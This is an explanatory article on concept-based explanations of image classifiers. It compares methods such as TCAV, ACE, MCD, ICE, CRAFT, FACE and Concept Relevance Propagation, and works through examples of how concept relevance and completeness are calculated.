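# How concept relevance, prototypes and completeness characterise what a neural network has learned

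## What does it mean to explain a network by its concepts?

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which performs simple arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before. The weights in that arithmetic come from training on examples, not from a programmer. An image classifier, one common kind of network, takes a photograph and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "police van" or "zebra". It may contain millions of weights, hardly any of which mean anything to a person. Researchers in explainable AI try to describe, in terms people can follow, how such a network arrives at its output.

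Concept-based explanation describes a network through concepts, which are recurring patterns in its internal activations (the numbers its layers produce on the way to an output). Some of these patterns match things a person could name, like "tyre" or "fur". A concept can be a single unit of the network, a direction in the space of possible activations, or a subspace spanned by several directions. Anyone who offers a list of concepts as an explanation should also show how much each concept contributes and whether the list leaves out anything that matters. Early methods addressed the contribution of each concept but mostly ignored whether the list was complete.

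### From a photograph to a class score

A classifier f might receive a photograph of a police van, 224 pixels wide and 224 high. Concept methods split f into two parts at a chosen layer, where they look for concepts. The first part, h, turns the photograph into activations, and the second part, g, turns those activations into class scores, so f(x) = g(h(x)) for any image x. The split doesn't change the network. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) uses these letters, while some other papers swap them.

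For an image classifier, h usually outputs a grid. In VGG-16, an older classifier, the grid at the fifth convolutional layer has 7 rows and 7 columns, with 512 numbers in each cell (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019, *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*). Each cell is a spatial location that draws on a square of 164 by 164 pixels in the photograph, so the squares for neighbouring cells overlap a good deal. Each of the 512 numbers belongs to a channel, which is the output of one filter that the layer applies everywhere in the picture. One channel might respond to dark curved edges, another to saturated blue. The 512 numbers at one location form its feature vector, so the photograph of the van becomes 49 feature vectors, including one for a patch around the rear wheel and another for a patch around the blue lights.

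How complicated g is depends on the network. In VGG-16 several more non-linear layers follow the grid. In ResNets, the family of classifiers that Vielhaben and colleagues use in their main experiments, only two steps come after the last grid. Pooling averages the feature vectors over all locations and leaves a single feature vector, φ, for the whole photograph. The linear head then takes the weight vector w of a class, which holds one weight per channel, multiplies each channel's average by its weight, sums the products and adds a constant b, the bias:

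logit = w · φ + b

The logit is the raw score of a class, before a final step turns all the scores into probabilities. Suppose one channel has the value 4.9 at a location on the blue lights and zero at the other 48. Pooling averages the 49 values to 4.9 / 49 = 0.1. If the class "police van" gives the channel a weight of 2, the channel adds 0.2 to the police van logit. A negative weight would lower the logit.

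Because both steps are linear, one can split the logit, apart from the bias, by channel, location or concept, and the pieces add up exactly. At an earlier layer, non-linear steps still follow, so an exact split is no longer automatic.

### Where, but not what

Dividing the logit among locations gives a heatmap. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced one such method, class activation mapping, which projects the class score back onto the last grid to highlight the regions of the photograph that count towards the class. Saliency maps look similar, but they record how much the logit would change if a given pixel changed slightly. For the van, either map might highlight the area around the wheels and the front door.

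But the heatmap reduces 512 numbers at each location to one. A patch can be highlighted because the network responds there to black rubber, a round outline, lettering on the door above, or a mixture of these, and the map looks the same in every case. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) says that such maps "show where the model looks but not what it sees". In its example, a ResNet labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". The heatmap marks a region but doesn't explain the mistake. A concept analysis of the same photograph points to "dirt", which is common in pictures of shovels, and "ski pants", which people wear when they clear snow. These names are the researchers' interpretation of the patterns, but they suggest how the error arose.

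*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) reports the same gap in a network that estimates a person's age. The heatmaps for a small child, a young adult and someone over 60 all mark the eye region. Only an analysis by concept shows that large irises count towards the youngest age group and heavy wrinkles towards the oldest.

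A heatmap also covers only one photograph. To learn how the network recognises police vans in general, a person has to look through many heatmaps and generalise, and their own expectations influence what they conclude. Someone who already thinks that wheels matter will find plenty of vans with highlighted wheels. Vielhaben and colleagues call this procedure "prone to human confirmation bias" and add that nobody knows how the concepts a reader imagines in this way correspond to what the model computes.

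Some experimental evidence supports this worry. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained classifiers on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, which showed roughly whether each relied on the object or the text. Fifty people looked at saliency maps from two of the networks and rated how important the image and the caption had been. They correctly identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

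Achtibat and colleagues ran a comparable test, in which participants judged whether a thick black border around a picture had influenced the prediction. With maps from Integrated Gradients, a widely used gradient method, people recognised a real influence in 53.7% of cases and correctly ruled one out in 49.7%, yet they reported the highest confidence of any group, about 77%. With maps from Grad-CAM, which generalises class activation mapping, people were better at recognising a real influence (74.9%) but hardly better at ruling one out (52.6%). Heatmaps can therefore help, but a border is an easy case for them because the question is about location. Both studies also come from groups that were proposing a concept method to replace heatmaps, so independent tests would be useful.

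### TCAV: concepts that people supply

Kim and colleagues instead proposed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). To test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", an analyst collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures. For one class, 30 pictures per concept from an image search were enough. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the activations at a chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side. For each photograph of a zebra, the analyst then calculates whether moving the activations slightly in that direction would raise the zebra logit. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which it would.

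Even a random set of pictures yields a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, against different batches of random pictures, and discard a concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This removed a spuriously high score for "dotted" in the zebra class. The remaining results were often sensible (red for fire engines, stripes for zebras) and sometimes uncomfortable, such as the high relevance of the concept "female" to the class "apron".

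In the caption experiment, TCAV scores closely matched what the networks relied on. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, also report that people given TCAV scores almost always identified the right source. The original paper describes a human trial of saliency maps only, so the match between the scores and the networks is better supported than the comparison between people given TCAV scores and people given saliency maps.

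The TCAV score measures how often a concept raises the logit for a class but not by how much, so a concept that raises the zebra logit only slightly in every photograph gets a perfect score. The method can also test only concepts that somebody has thought of and illustrated, so it will miss any concept the network relies on that nobody suspects.

### ACE: concepts found in the data

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduces ACE, a method meant to remove that dependence. ACE takes 50 photographs of one class and cuts each photograph three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the pieces range from patches of texture to whole objects. It enlarges every segment to the network's input size, pads it with grey, and passes it through the network. It then clusters segments with similar activations. ACE drops outlying segments, as well as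 clusters that come from only one or a few photographs. Each remaining cluster is a candidate concept, ranked by its TCAV score.

Ghorbani and colleagues found that the tyres and police lettering were important for identifying police vans in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, but the asphalt was not. For basketball, the players' jerseys ranked above the ball. Of the 50 training photographs the researchers inspected, 48 contained a jersey. An analyst choosing concepts by hand might well have tested only the ball.

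ACE sometimes returns concepts that people regard as duplicates, such as separate ones for wavy, calm and shiny sea. Fel and colleagues point out that each segment can belong to only one cluster, and that discarding outliers may lose information. Vielhaben and colleagues object that the segments come from an algorithm that does not use the network, and that a stretched patch on a grey background resembles nothing in the training data.

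*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) still divides methods for already trained networks into "detection", which uses supplied concepts, and "discovery", which finds concepts in the network. Supplied concepts need labelled examples, whereas discovered ones matter to the model but need not make sense to people, as *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) notes. *Interpreto* (2025), a library for explaining transformer models, concentrates on discovery and leaves supplied concepts for a later version.

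### Are the concepts enough?

Neither method shows that the concepts it lists account for the predictions. A list for "police van" might consist of tyres, windows and headlights, all with high scores. These concepts are related to the class, but a plumber's van has them too, so they cannot be all that separates a police van from other vans. Nobody could tell from the scores that the livery is missing. Yeh and colleagues raised this objection in 2019, arguing that ten concepts may all have high TCAV scores and still be "very insufficient" for understanding the predictions.

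Ghorbani and colleagues had partly answered the question. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the segments belonging to the top five concepts were enough to reach "within 80% of the original accuracy", and removing those segments made the network misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had classified correctly. This is good evidence that the top concepts matter, but it is an average over 100 classes and comes from adding and deleting patches of photographs. It does not show how much of a logit comes from the concepts and how much from elsewhere.

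Vielhaben and colleagues applied their method, MCD, to a ResNet and a photograph of a police van, and found concepts that they read as windows, livery, blue lights and tyres, along with a building and a remainder that is mostly background. Concept activation is how strongly a concept is present in a photograph, whether or not it affects the prediction, so tyres can fill the foreground and still have little effect on the prediction. Sample-level relevance, which the papers call "local", is how much a concept adds to the logit for one photograph, such as the amount the blue lights add to the police van logit here. Class-level relevance, or "global" relevance, is a concept's importance for the class as a whole, and it may be high for livery even if mud hides the livery on this van. Concept prototypes are the photographs, or parts of photographs, that activate a concept most strongly, and a person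 names a concept "tyres" because its prototypes all show tyres. Completeness is the extent to which the listed concepts together cover what the model uses to score a photograph as a police van.

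## How are concepts found in a network's activations?

Concept discovery is the search for recurring structure in a network's feature vectors. For example, running 400 photographs of police vans through ResNet50, a 50-layer ResNet, produces 19,600 feature vectors in the last grid, one for each of 49 locations per photograph. Each vector is a list of 2,048 numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Methods differ in the shape they use to represent a concept, how they group the points, and which pieces of the photographs they use to produce them.

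### Four shapes a concept can have

Vielhaben and colleagues compare four definitions of a concept, each of which includes the previous one as a special case. The narrowest equates a concept with a single unit, which in an image classifier is one channel. For example, channel 212 alone might represent "tyre". This definition assumes that training has aligned concepts with individual channels, but nothing in ordinary training requires that alignment.

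The second definition allows a concept to be a direction, meaning a weighted mixture of channels, as long as all the concepts are at right angles to each other. This keeps the arithmetic simple, because the amount of one concept in a feature vector doesn't depend on which other concepts are on the list. But it also rules out natural similarities between concepts. An animal's head and its fur, for example, tend to appear together, and the network may well represent them by directions less than 90 degrees apart. The third definition therefore allows directions at any angle to each other. TCAV and ACE both use concepts of this kind.

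MCD uses the fourth definition, in which a concept is a subspace, the set of all vectors a₁c₁ + … + a_d c_d, where c₁ to c_d are the concept's basis vectors and the a's are any numbers. The activations for tyres seen from the side, from the front and under a layer of mud may not lie along one direction, but they could share a plane or a higher-dimensional subspace. The dimension d can differ between concepts.

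All four shapes are flat, which Vielhaben and colleagues justify by the linear head that follows the last grid. The head's output for a class depends only on how far a feature vector extends along the class's weight vector w, so if a concept followed a curve through feature space, the head could not use the curvature. At earlier layers, where non-linear steps follow, curved structures could matter, and a flat subspace is only an approximation.

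The argument supports linear structures in general more than it supports large subspaces. For a single class, one direction (w itself) is enough to reproduce every logit, so the reason to use several dimensions must be how well they describe the variety in the activations. A disadvantage of subspaces is that they lack a direction's single scale from less to more of a concept, so two quite different feature vectors in a 40-dimensional subspace can count as equally strong examples of the same concept.

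### MCD step by step

A toy layer with four channels is enough to follow the algorithm. Suppose it produces these five feature vectors:

v₁ = (2, 1, 0, 0), v₂ = (1, 2, 0, 0), v₃ = (3, 3, 0, 0), v₄ = (0, 0, 1, 1), v₅ = (0, 0, 9, 9)

The first three could come from patches of tyre, and the last two from a dim blue light and a bright one.

MCD begins by trying to rebuild each vector from as few of the others as possible. Here v₃ = v₁ + v₂, v₁ = v₃ − v₂, and v₅ = 9v₄. The tyre vectors are no help in rebuilding the lights, or the lights in rebuilding the tyres, because they use different channels. This is the idea behind sparse subspace clustering: the cheapest way to rebuild a vector is usually from others in the same subspace. With all the vectors as columns of a matrix Φ, the method looks for coefficients rᵢ such that

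φᵢ = Φrᵢ, with rᵢᵢ = 0 and most other coefficients zero

The condition rᵢᵢ = 0 prevents a vector from being used to reconstruct itself. Real activations are noisy, so the equation holds only approximately. Vielhaben and colleagues fit the coefficients with an elastic net, a standard method that balances sparsity against robustness to noise. They fix the parameter for this balance at 10 to save computing time, and report that values from 5 to 50 gave similar results.

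MCD next removes outliers, which are vectors that belong to no common subspace. Rebuilding such a vector takes a large sum of absolute coefficients. Vielhaben and colleagues put the cut-off at the 75th percentile of this sum and fit the coefficients again for the remaining vectors. They criticise ACE for its heuristics, but this cut-off is also a heuristic, and it apparently removes about a quarter of the vectors. Unlike ACE, MCD later accounts for whatever its concepts do not cover.

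The coefficients then serve as links between vectors: if R is the matrix of all coefficients, |R| + |Rᵀ| gives the strength of the link between each pair. Spectral clustering uses these strengths to divide the vectors into groups with strong links within them and weak links between them. The Laplacian, a matrix calculated from the links, has one eigenvalue close to zero for each nearly separate group, so the number of eigenvalues below the largest gap suggests how many groups to use. An analyst can also choose the number directly. In the toy layer, the groups are {v₁, v₂, v₃} and {v₄, v₅}.

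Principal component analysis (PCA) finds a basis for each group. The first component is the direction along which the group varies most, and each later one captures the most remaining variation at right angles to those before it. A 1971 heuristic by Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Olsen estimates how many components are needed to describe the group. In the toy example, the tyres need two and the lights need one, the direction (0, 0, 1, 1). For ten ImageNet classes and a ResNet50 with updated weights, the concepts had 44 dimensions on average, in a feature space of 2,048.

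The last step adds the orthogonal complement, the part of feature space at right angles to every concept. In the toy layer it is the direction (0, 0, 1, −1). A new feature vector can now be split completely:

(4, 2, 3, 1) = (4, 2, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 2, 2) + (0, 0, 1, −1)

The first piece belongs to the tyres, the second to the lights and the third to neither.

Such a split is useful only if it is unique. Vielhaben and colleagues assume that any two concepts share only the zero vector, and report that this held in all their experiments. Uniqueness requires the stronger condition that each concept shares only the zero vector with the combined span of the others. For example, three different lines through the origin in a plane meet only at zero, yet any vector in the plane can be divided among them in infinitely many ways. With around five concepts of 44 dimensions each, such an overlap is unlikely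 in a 2,048-dimensional space, but long lists of large subspaces would need a check.

### Other ways to group the vectors

MCD's parts can be exchanged, and Vielhaben and colleagues test three variants. The first replaces sparse subspace clustering with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats. This finds compact clumps rather than subspaces. In the toy layer, v₄ is about 2.6 units from v₁ but 11.3 from v₅, so k-means with two groups would put the dim light with the tyres and leave the bright light on its own. A vector's distance from zero partly reflects how strongly a pattern is present, so k-means can separate vectors that contain the same pattern at different strengths. PCA then builds a basis for each clump as before. The resulting concepts were larger, at 75 dimensions on average, and closer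 to each other in direction.

The second variant applies PCA to all the feature vectors at once. It needs no clustering because each principal component is a concept, but every concept is one-dimensional and orthogonal to the others. It takes well over a hundred of them to match the completeness of about five MCD concepts.

A third variant keeps the MCD subspaces but forces them to be orthogonal. It first picks the subspace that covers most of what the class relies on. It then rotates the others until they are at right angles to it, picks the most useful of those, and repeats. If two concepts for a dog, such as head and fur, share a component, the one picked first keeps it and the other keeps only what remains. This probably explains why the variant tends to give one broad concept and several narrow ones.

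Vielhaben and colleagues misleadingly label the PCA variant "ICE". *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduced ICE; it recommends non-negative matrix factorisation and uses PCA and k-means for comparison. The MCD paper's comparisons with "ICE" are therefore comparisons with PCA, which ICE's inventors advised against.

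Non-negative matrix factorisation starts from a table A with one feature vector per row, and approximates it as the product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ SP, with every entry of S and P at least zero

Each row of P is a concept, represented as a direction in feature space. Each row of S gives the amount of each concept in the corresponding feature vector. The fit minimises the squared differences between A and SP. Because S and P have no negative entries, concepts can only add up, not cancel out. This suits networks that use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, because their activations are never negative either.

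Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a sketch of two concepts, "eyes" and "mouth". In it, one of the PCA directions points towards negative values, which don't occur in the network, and k-means can place two clusters along nearly the same direction. The factorisation finds directions that match the two concepts. The sketch is not a measurement, but it offers a plausible reason why PCA reproduces a network's predictions slightly better while people find its concepts harder to recognise.

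ICE applies the factorisation to individual grid locations. For a new photograph, it keeps P fixed and solves only for S. An analyst can then pass the product SP through the rest of the network to measure what was lost in the factorisation, whereas ACE has no comparable way to pass its concepts back through the network.

CRAFT also uses non-negative factorisation, but on activations from crops of the photographs. Fel and colleagues enlarge each crop to the input size and average the activations over it. Crops need no grey filling, and many networks are trained on similar crops, though enlarging them still changes the scale. According to Fel and colleagues, ICE finds only localised concepts and would treat grass at the top of a picture as different from grass at the bottom. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' description of ICE, because the rows of their table don't record where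 in the picture they came from.

Neither method is guaranteed to find the best factorisation. Solvers improve S and P in turn until they reach a local minimum, and the solution is generally not unique. A different starting point can therefore produce a different list of concepts from the same network.

### HU-MCD: segments that people recognise

The grid divides photographs crudely. A cell can cover half a tyre and some road, so MCD's maps look blocky. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) proposes HU-MCD, which replaces grid cells with segments from the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects and their parts. HU-MCD uses the finest division available for each photograph and ignores segments that cover less than 1% of the image. The paper's experiments use 400 photographs per class.

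Segments are irregular in shape, but the network requires a full rectangle as input. ACE pads the segment with grey, and the network may respond to the grey or to the outline of the padded area. HU-MCD adapts a scheme by Sriram Balasubramanian and Soheil Feizi that passes a mask through the network along with the image. After each layer, the scheme discards activations that depend only on the masked area, so the network behaves roughly as though it accepted inputs of any shape.

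The edges still need care because a filter there covers both visible and hidden pixels. The original scheme pads the boundary with averages of neighbouring visible pixels, but Segment Anything follows outlines so closely that padding could reduce a tyre to a uniform patch with no recognisable shape. Grobrügge and colleagues therefore run the first convolution on the unmasked picture and start masking after it. In ResNet50 the first filter is 7 pixels wide, so a narrow band of context gets through and the tyre keeps its outline. For a large background segment, the same band would reveal the shape of whatever stands in front of it, so if a segment covers more than a quarter of the picture, they shrink it by the width of the filter.

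The method then follows MCD. It groups the segments by sparse subspace clustering, uses PCA to find a basis for each group, and adds an orthogonal complement. The number of groups equals the average number of segments per photograph.

The objection that Vielhaben and colleagues raised against ACE also applies to HU-MCD, because its segments also come from outside the network. Segment Anything was trained on outlines that people had checked or drawn, which should make the concepts easier to name. But if the classifier relies on a pattern that crosses several segments, or one too small to count as a segment, HU-MCD has no segment for it. The orthogonal complement can show that the segments have missed something, but not what they have missed.

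### FACE: concepts that preserve the prediction

Ordinary factorisation minimises the error in reconstructing the activations, regardless of how the classifier uses them. An error of 1 in a channel to which a class gives zero weight does not change that class's logit, while an error of 0.1 in a channel with a weight of 20 shifts the logit by 2. The factorisation still penalises the first error more, because it is larger.

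Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, add the prediction to the goal. Let p be the class probabilities that the network computes from the original activations A, and q those it computes from the reconstruction SP. FACE looks for non-negative S and P that minimise

½‖A − SP‖² + λ · KL(p‖q)

The first term is the usual reconstruction error. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q departs from p and is zero when they are equal. The number λ sets the weight given to matching the prediction relative to reconstructing the activations. Pinsker's inequality guarantees that the absolute differences between the probabilities in p and q add up to at most √(2 · KL). This guarantee is weak if the divergence is still high after fitting.

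The usual update rules for factorisation don't work with the extra term, so FACE changes S and P by a small step that reduces the total, sets any negative entries to zero, and repeats until the total hardly changes. The original network stays fixed. Bhusal and colleagues use 64-pixel crops as inputs, taken from photographs the network classified correctly, at least 1,000 per class for ImageNet. With 1,500 photographs and 25 concepts, the fit took about 26 seconds on an older graphics card.

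The extra term's contribution is less clear. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, Bhusal and colleagues found an average divergence of 0.302 at every λ they tried from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵, 0.420 at λ = 0.1, and 1.744 at λ = 10⁵. A penalty that works should reduce the divergence as it gets stronger. At 10⁻²⁵ the penalty is practically absent, yet the divergence is the same at 10⁻⁵, the value they use to study how many concepts ImageNet needs. They report that a small penalty improved results when they removed and restored concepts, but any advantage over CRAFT on ImageNet could also come from the starting point or the way they run the fit.

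The idea has better support on CelebA, a collection of portraits that Bhusal and colleagues sorted into four classes. Results kept improving up to a λ of about 10⁵, and the network still assigned the right class. They suggest this is because four probabilities are easier to match than a thousand.

### The choices left to the user

All of these methods still need an analyst. The table shows what each method groups and how it sets the number of concepts.

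| Method | Pieces it groups | Grouping | Shape of a concept | Number of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCD | Grid locations | Sparse subspace clustering | Subspace | Spectral gap, a chosen number, or enough for a chosen completeness score |
| ICE | Grid locations | Non-negative factorisation | Direction | Chosen by the user, 10 in its human study |
| CRAFT | Random crops | Non-negative factorisation | Direction | Chosen by the user, typically 25 |
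| HU-MCD | Segments | Sparse subspace clustering | Subspace | Average number of segments per photograph |
| FACE | 64-pixel crops | Factorisation with a prediction penalty | Direction | Chosen by the user, typically 25 |

The choice of photographs limits which concepts a method can find. MCD accepts photographs of one class or of all classes together. With one class, the concepts describe variation among, say, police vans, and may reveal little about what separates police vans from buses. Fel and colleagues select photographs by the network's prediction rather than the correct label. A bus that the network mistakes for a police van therefore stays in the set, and the pattern behind the mistake may stay with it. FACE keeps only photographs that the network classifies correctly, which makes such patterns easier to miss.

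Changing the number of concepts can change the concepts themselves. PCA keeps the first ten concepts the same when an eleventh is added, but non-negative factorisation, as Zhang and colleagues note, finds a new set of directions each time the number changes. A concept that looks like "livery" in a list of 10 may split in two in a list of 25, or its parts may move into other concepts. An analyst who sees a concept at only one setting has weaker grounds for saying the network learned it.

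The concepts found also depend on the layer, since early layers respond mainly to edges and textures, and later ones to parts and whole objects. Fel and colleagues point out that a classifier has to bring examples of the same class closer together towards the output, and that this can merge distinct concepts. If a concept from a late layer makes no sense, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that activate it most and factorises their activations at an earlier layer. In one example, this breaks up a concept for the class "parachute".

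Zhang and colleagues prefer the last grid because a linear head gives each concept direction the same weight in every photograph. At an earlier layer, a concept's effect can change from one photograph to the next, so they have to average it across photographs. MCD can find concepts and map where they occur at any layer, but it splits the logit exactly only at the last grid.

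## How much did each concept contribute to one prediction?

In a network that ends in a linear head, as a ResNet does, sample-level relevance can be calculated exactly. The photograph's feature vector is split into one part per concept, and each concept's relevance is the dot product of its part with the class's weight vector. If non-linear steps separate the concepts from the score, there is no single correct way to divide the score among them, and different rules can give different answers.

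### Splitting the logit

Vielhaben and colleagues split the pooled feature vector φ into a part φ^l for each concept l and a part φ^⊥ for the orthogonal complement:

φ = φ^1 + φ^2 + … + φ^n + φ^⊥

The superscripts are labels, not powers. The relevance of concept l for a class with weight vector w is

r^l = φ^l · w

and the complement gets r^⊥ = φ^⊥ · w in the same way. All the relevances together give

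r^1 + r^2 + … + r^n + r^⊥ = φ · w = logit − b

This equality, called the completeness relation, holds because the head is linear. The bias b stays outside the sum because the head adds the same b for every photograph. The calculation uses the network's existing weights and needs no retraining.

For example, in a layer with three channels, let concept 1 be the line through (1, 0, 0) and concept 2 the line through (1, 1, 0). The complement is then the line through (0, 0, 1). The class has the weight vector w = (2, 1, 1), and a photograph has the feature vector φ = (3, 1, 2).

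Only concept 2 reaches the second channel, so the 1 in that channel must come from it, and its part is (1, 1, 0). This leaves 2 in the first channel for concept 1. The third channel belongs to the complement. Concept activation is the length of each part, and relevance is its product with w:

| | Part of φ | Activation | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| Concept 2 | (1, 1, 0) | about 1.41 | 3 |
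| Complement | (0, 0, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Total | (3, 1, 2) | | 9 |

The total matches the direct calculation, 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 9. The complement is as active as concept 1 but only half as relevant, because the complement's channel has a weight of 1 for this class instead of 2. Concept 2 is the least active of the three, yet it contributes more than the complement.

Unless the concepts are orthogonal, the split has to cover all of them at once. Projecting φ onto each concept separately would give (3, 0, 0) for concept 1 and (2, 2, 0) for concept 2, with a relevance of 6 each. Adding the complement's 2 gives 14, which is too high because the two concepts' directions overlap and the overlap is counted twice. The overlap also makes a concept's relevance depend on which other concepts are on the list. Without concept 2, the relevance of concept 1 rises from 4 to 6, although neither the photograph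 nor the network has changed.

The complement is also necessary for the exact sum. Without it, the example would account for 7 of the 9 points. ICE has no complement. It multiplies the average amount of each concept by the class's weight for that concept, and Kůr and colleagues show that these products, plus the bias, add up to the logit of the reconstructed activations. The original logit can differ from this sum by whatever the factorisation lost.

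The contributions add up exactly for any set of directions that spans the space, so an exact sum is only weak evidence for a particular set. If the line through (0, 1, 0) replaces concept 2, the contributions become 6, 1 and 2, which also add up to 9. Vielhaben and colleagues give a real example with a photograph of a golden retriever. With k-means, all three concepts share the relevance, and with sparse subspace clustering, four of the five concepts contribute notably. In both variants that force concepts to be orthogonal, only one concept contributes notably. All four decompositions explain the same logit completely, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

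### From a number to a heatmap

The same step works at each location of the grid before pooling. The feature vector φ_xy at column x and row y has relevance r^l_xy = φ^l_xy · w for concept l, and averaging r^l_xy over all locations gives r^l.

Suppose the feature vector (3, 1, 2) is the average of two locations, (5, 1, 0) on the left of the photograph and (1, 1, 4) on the right. On the left, concept 1, concept 2 and the complement contribute 8, 3 and 0. On the right, they contribute 0, 3 and 4. The averages are 4, 3 and 2, as before, but concept 1 contributes only on the left and the complement only on the right. Class activation mapping would show only the totals, 11 on the left and 7 on the right.

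MCD's relevance heatmaps therefore split an existing heatmap, the class map, into one map per concept. To lay these concept maps over the photograph, Vielhaben and colleagues enlarge the small grid by blending neighbouring values. This enlargement is also linear, so the concept maps still add up to the class map at every pixel. The enlarged maps are smooth, which can make them look more detailed than the grid is.

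MCD also draws an activation map for each concept from the length of φ^l_xy at every location. Vielhaben and colleagues scale these maps so that the longest feature vector in each photograph has length 1. The maps don't depend on a class, so they can also be made for a network that has not yet learned to classify.

### The police van

For the photograph of a police van, Vielhaben and colleagues added concepts until the completeness score, which measures how much of the class's weight vector the concepts cover, reached 0.5. Of the five concepts they found, the two that show windows and livery clearly dominate the logit. The blue lights, the building and the tyres also raise it, and only the complement lowers it.

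Most of these contributions are what one would hope for from a network that recognises police vans, but the building's positive contribution is harder to interpret. The network may have learned that police vans tend to stand in streets, or the building may produce activations that resemble parts of a van, and one photograph is not enough to tell which.

The complement's negative total could be the sum of large positive and negative contributions that mostly cancel out, so a small total does not show that the individual contributions are small. If the five concepts have the average size for this network, 44 dimensions, they take up about 220 of the 2,048 dimensions and leave more than 1,800 to the complement.

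Vielhaben and colleagues also compared each concept's activation map with the positive part of its relevance heatmap, and found a mean correlation of 0.45 across the test photographs and concepts of ten ImageNet classes. They treat this as a sanity check that relevance is high where the concept is strongly present. But some correlation follows from the method, because a location with no activation also has no relevance, and a correlation of 0.45 means the maps share only about 20% of their variance. The result is better evidence that the two maps carry different information, especially since it excludes negative relevance.

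### What negative relevance means

A concept has negative relevance when its part of the feature vector and the class's weight vector point more than 90 degrees apart. What this means depends on how the concept is represented. In ICE, each concept is a direction with a non-negative amount, so the class's weight for the concept determines the sign. A concept that counts against "police van" therefore does so in every photograph where it appears.

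In MCD, two feature vectors in the same subspace can lie on opposite sides of the class boundary. Vielhaben and colleagues interpret a concept's relevance roughly as how typical the instance in the image is for the class. So a tyre concept might raise the police van logit when the tyres look like a van's and lower it when they look like a tractor's.

Negative relevance can also come from the geometry of the concepts. Suppose the three-channel network receives a photograph with φ = (0, 1, 2). The second channel again requires one unit of concept 2, (1, 1, 0), which also adds 1 to the first channel. The first channel is at zero, so concept 1 must contribute (−1, 0, 0) to cancel this. The relevances are −2, 3 and 2, which correctly add up to 3, but concept 1 has negative relevance even though nothing in the photograph counts against the class. Its activation is still 1, because activation is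 a length and has no sign. The closer two concepts are in direction, the larger these cancelling contributions can become, so a strongly negative relevance alongside a strongly positive one may be an artefact.

A positive contribution to a class's logit does not always make that class more likely, because the final probabilities depend on how the logits compare. For the original photograph, a second class with the weight vector (3, 0, 1) would have contributions of 6, 3 and 2, a total of 11. Concept 1 adds 4 to the first class's logit but 6 to the second's, so it favours the second class. To explain why the network scored one class above another, one should multiply the concept parts by the difference between the two weight vectors. Here that gives −2 for concept 1 and zero for the rest, apart from any difference in the biases.

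### Concept Relevance Propagation

At an earlier layer, no single weight vector connects a concept to a class, because the concept's effect depends on which later units are active. Vielhaben and colleagues suggest approximating the rest of the network by a linear function around each photograph, but they do not test this. Achtibat and colleagues instead pass the score backwards through the actual layers. Their method, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

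In the forward direction, unit j receives the amount z_ij = a_i w_ij from each unit i in the layer below, which is that unit's activation times a weight. It adds these amounts up to z_j and applies a non-linear function such as ReLU. LRP then works in reverse. It starts with the logit of one class and sets the other outputs to zero. Once unit j has received a relevance R_j from above, LRP divides it among the units below in proportion to what they supplied:

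R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

The relevance R_i of a lower unit is the sum of what it receives from all the units above it. At the non-linear function, LRP passes the relevance through unchanged. Because the shares z_ij / z_j of each upper unit j add up to 1, the total relevance is the same in every layer. This is the conservation rule, the counterpart of MCD's completeness relation.

For example, suppose a unit with a relevance of 6 received the amounts 4, 2 and −3 from three units below it, so that z_j = 3. Those units get 4/3, 2/3 and −1 times 6, which is 8, 4 and −6, and the total is still 6. The third unit gets negative relevance because the amount it sent lowered z_j.

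CRP adds a mask at a chosen layer, which keeps the relevance of one channel and sets the relevance of all the others to zero, then continues propagating relevance down to the pixels. The resulting concept-conditional heatmap shows where in the photograph the channel's contribution came from, and its pixels sum to the channel's relevance for the prediction. Keeping several channels in one layer works like "or", while masking in different layers works like "and", as in "dog" at the output and "fur" further down.

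CRP treats each channel as one concept. It needs no complement because the channels make up the entire layer and their relevances add up to the logit. But the list of concepts may have hundreds of entries, and if the network spreads a concept over several channels, its relevance is split among them. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that sets of filters often encode a concept together.

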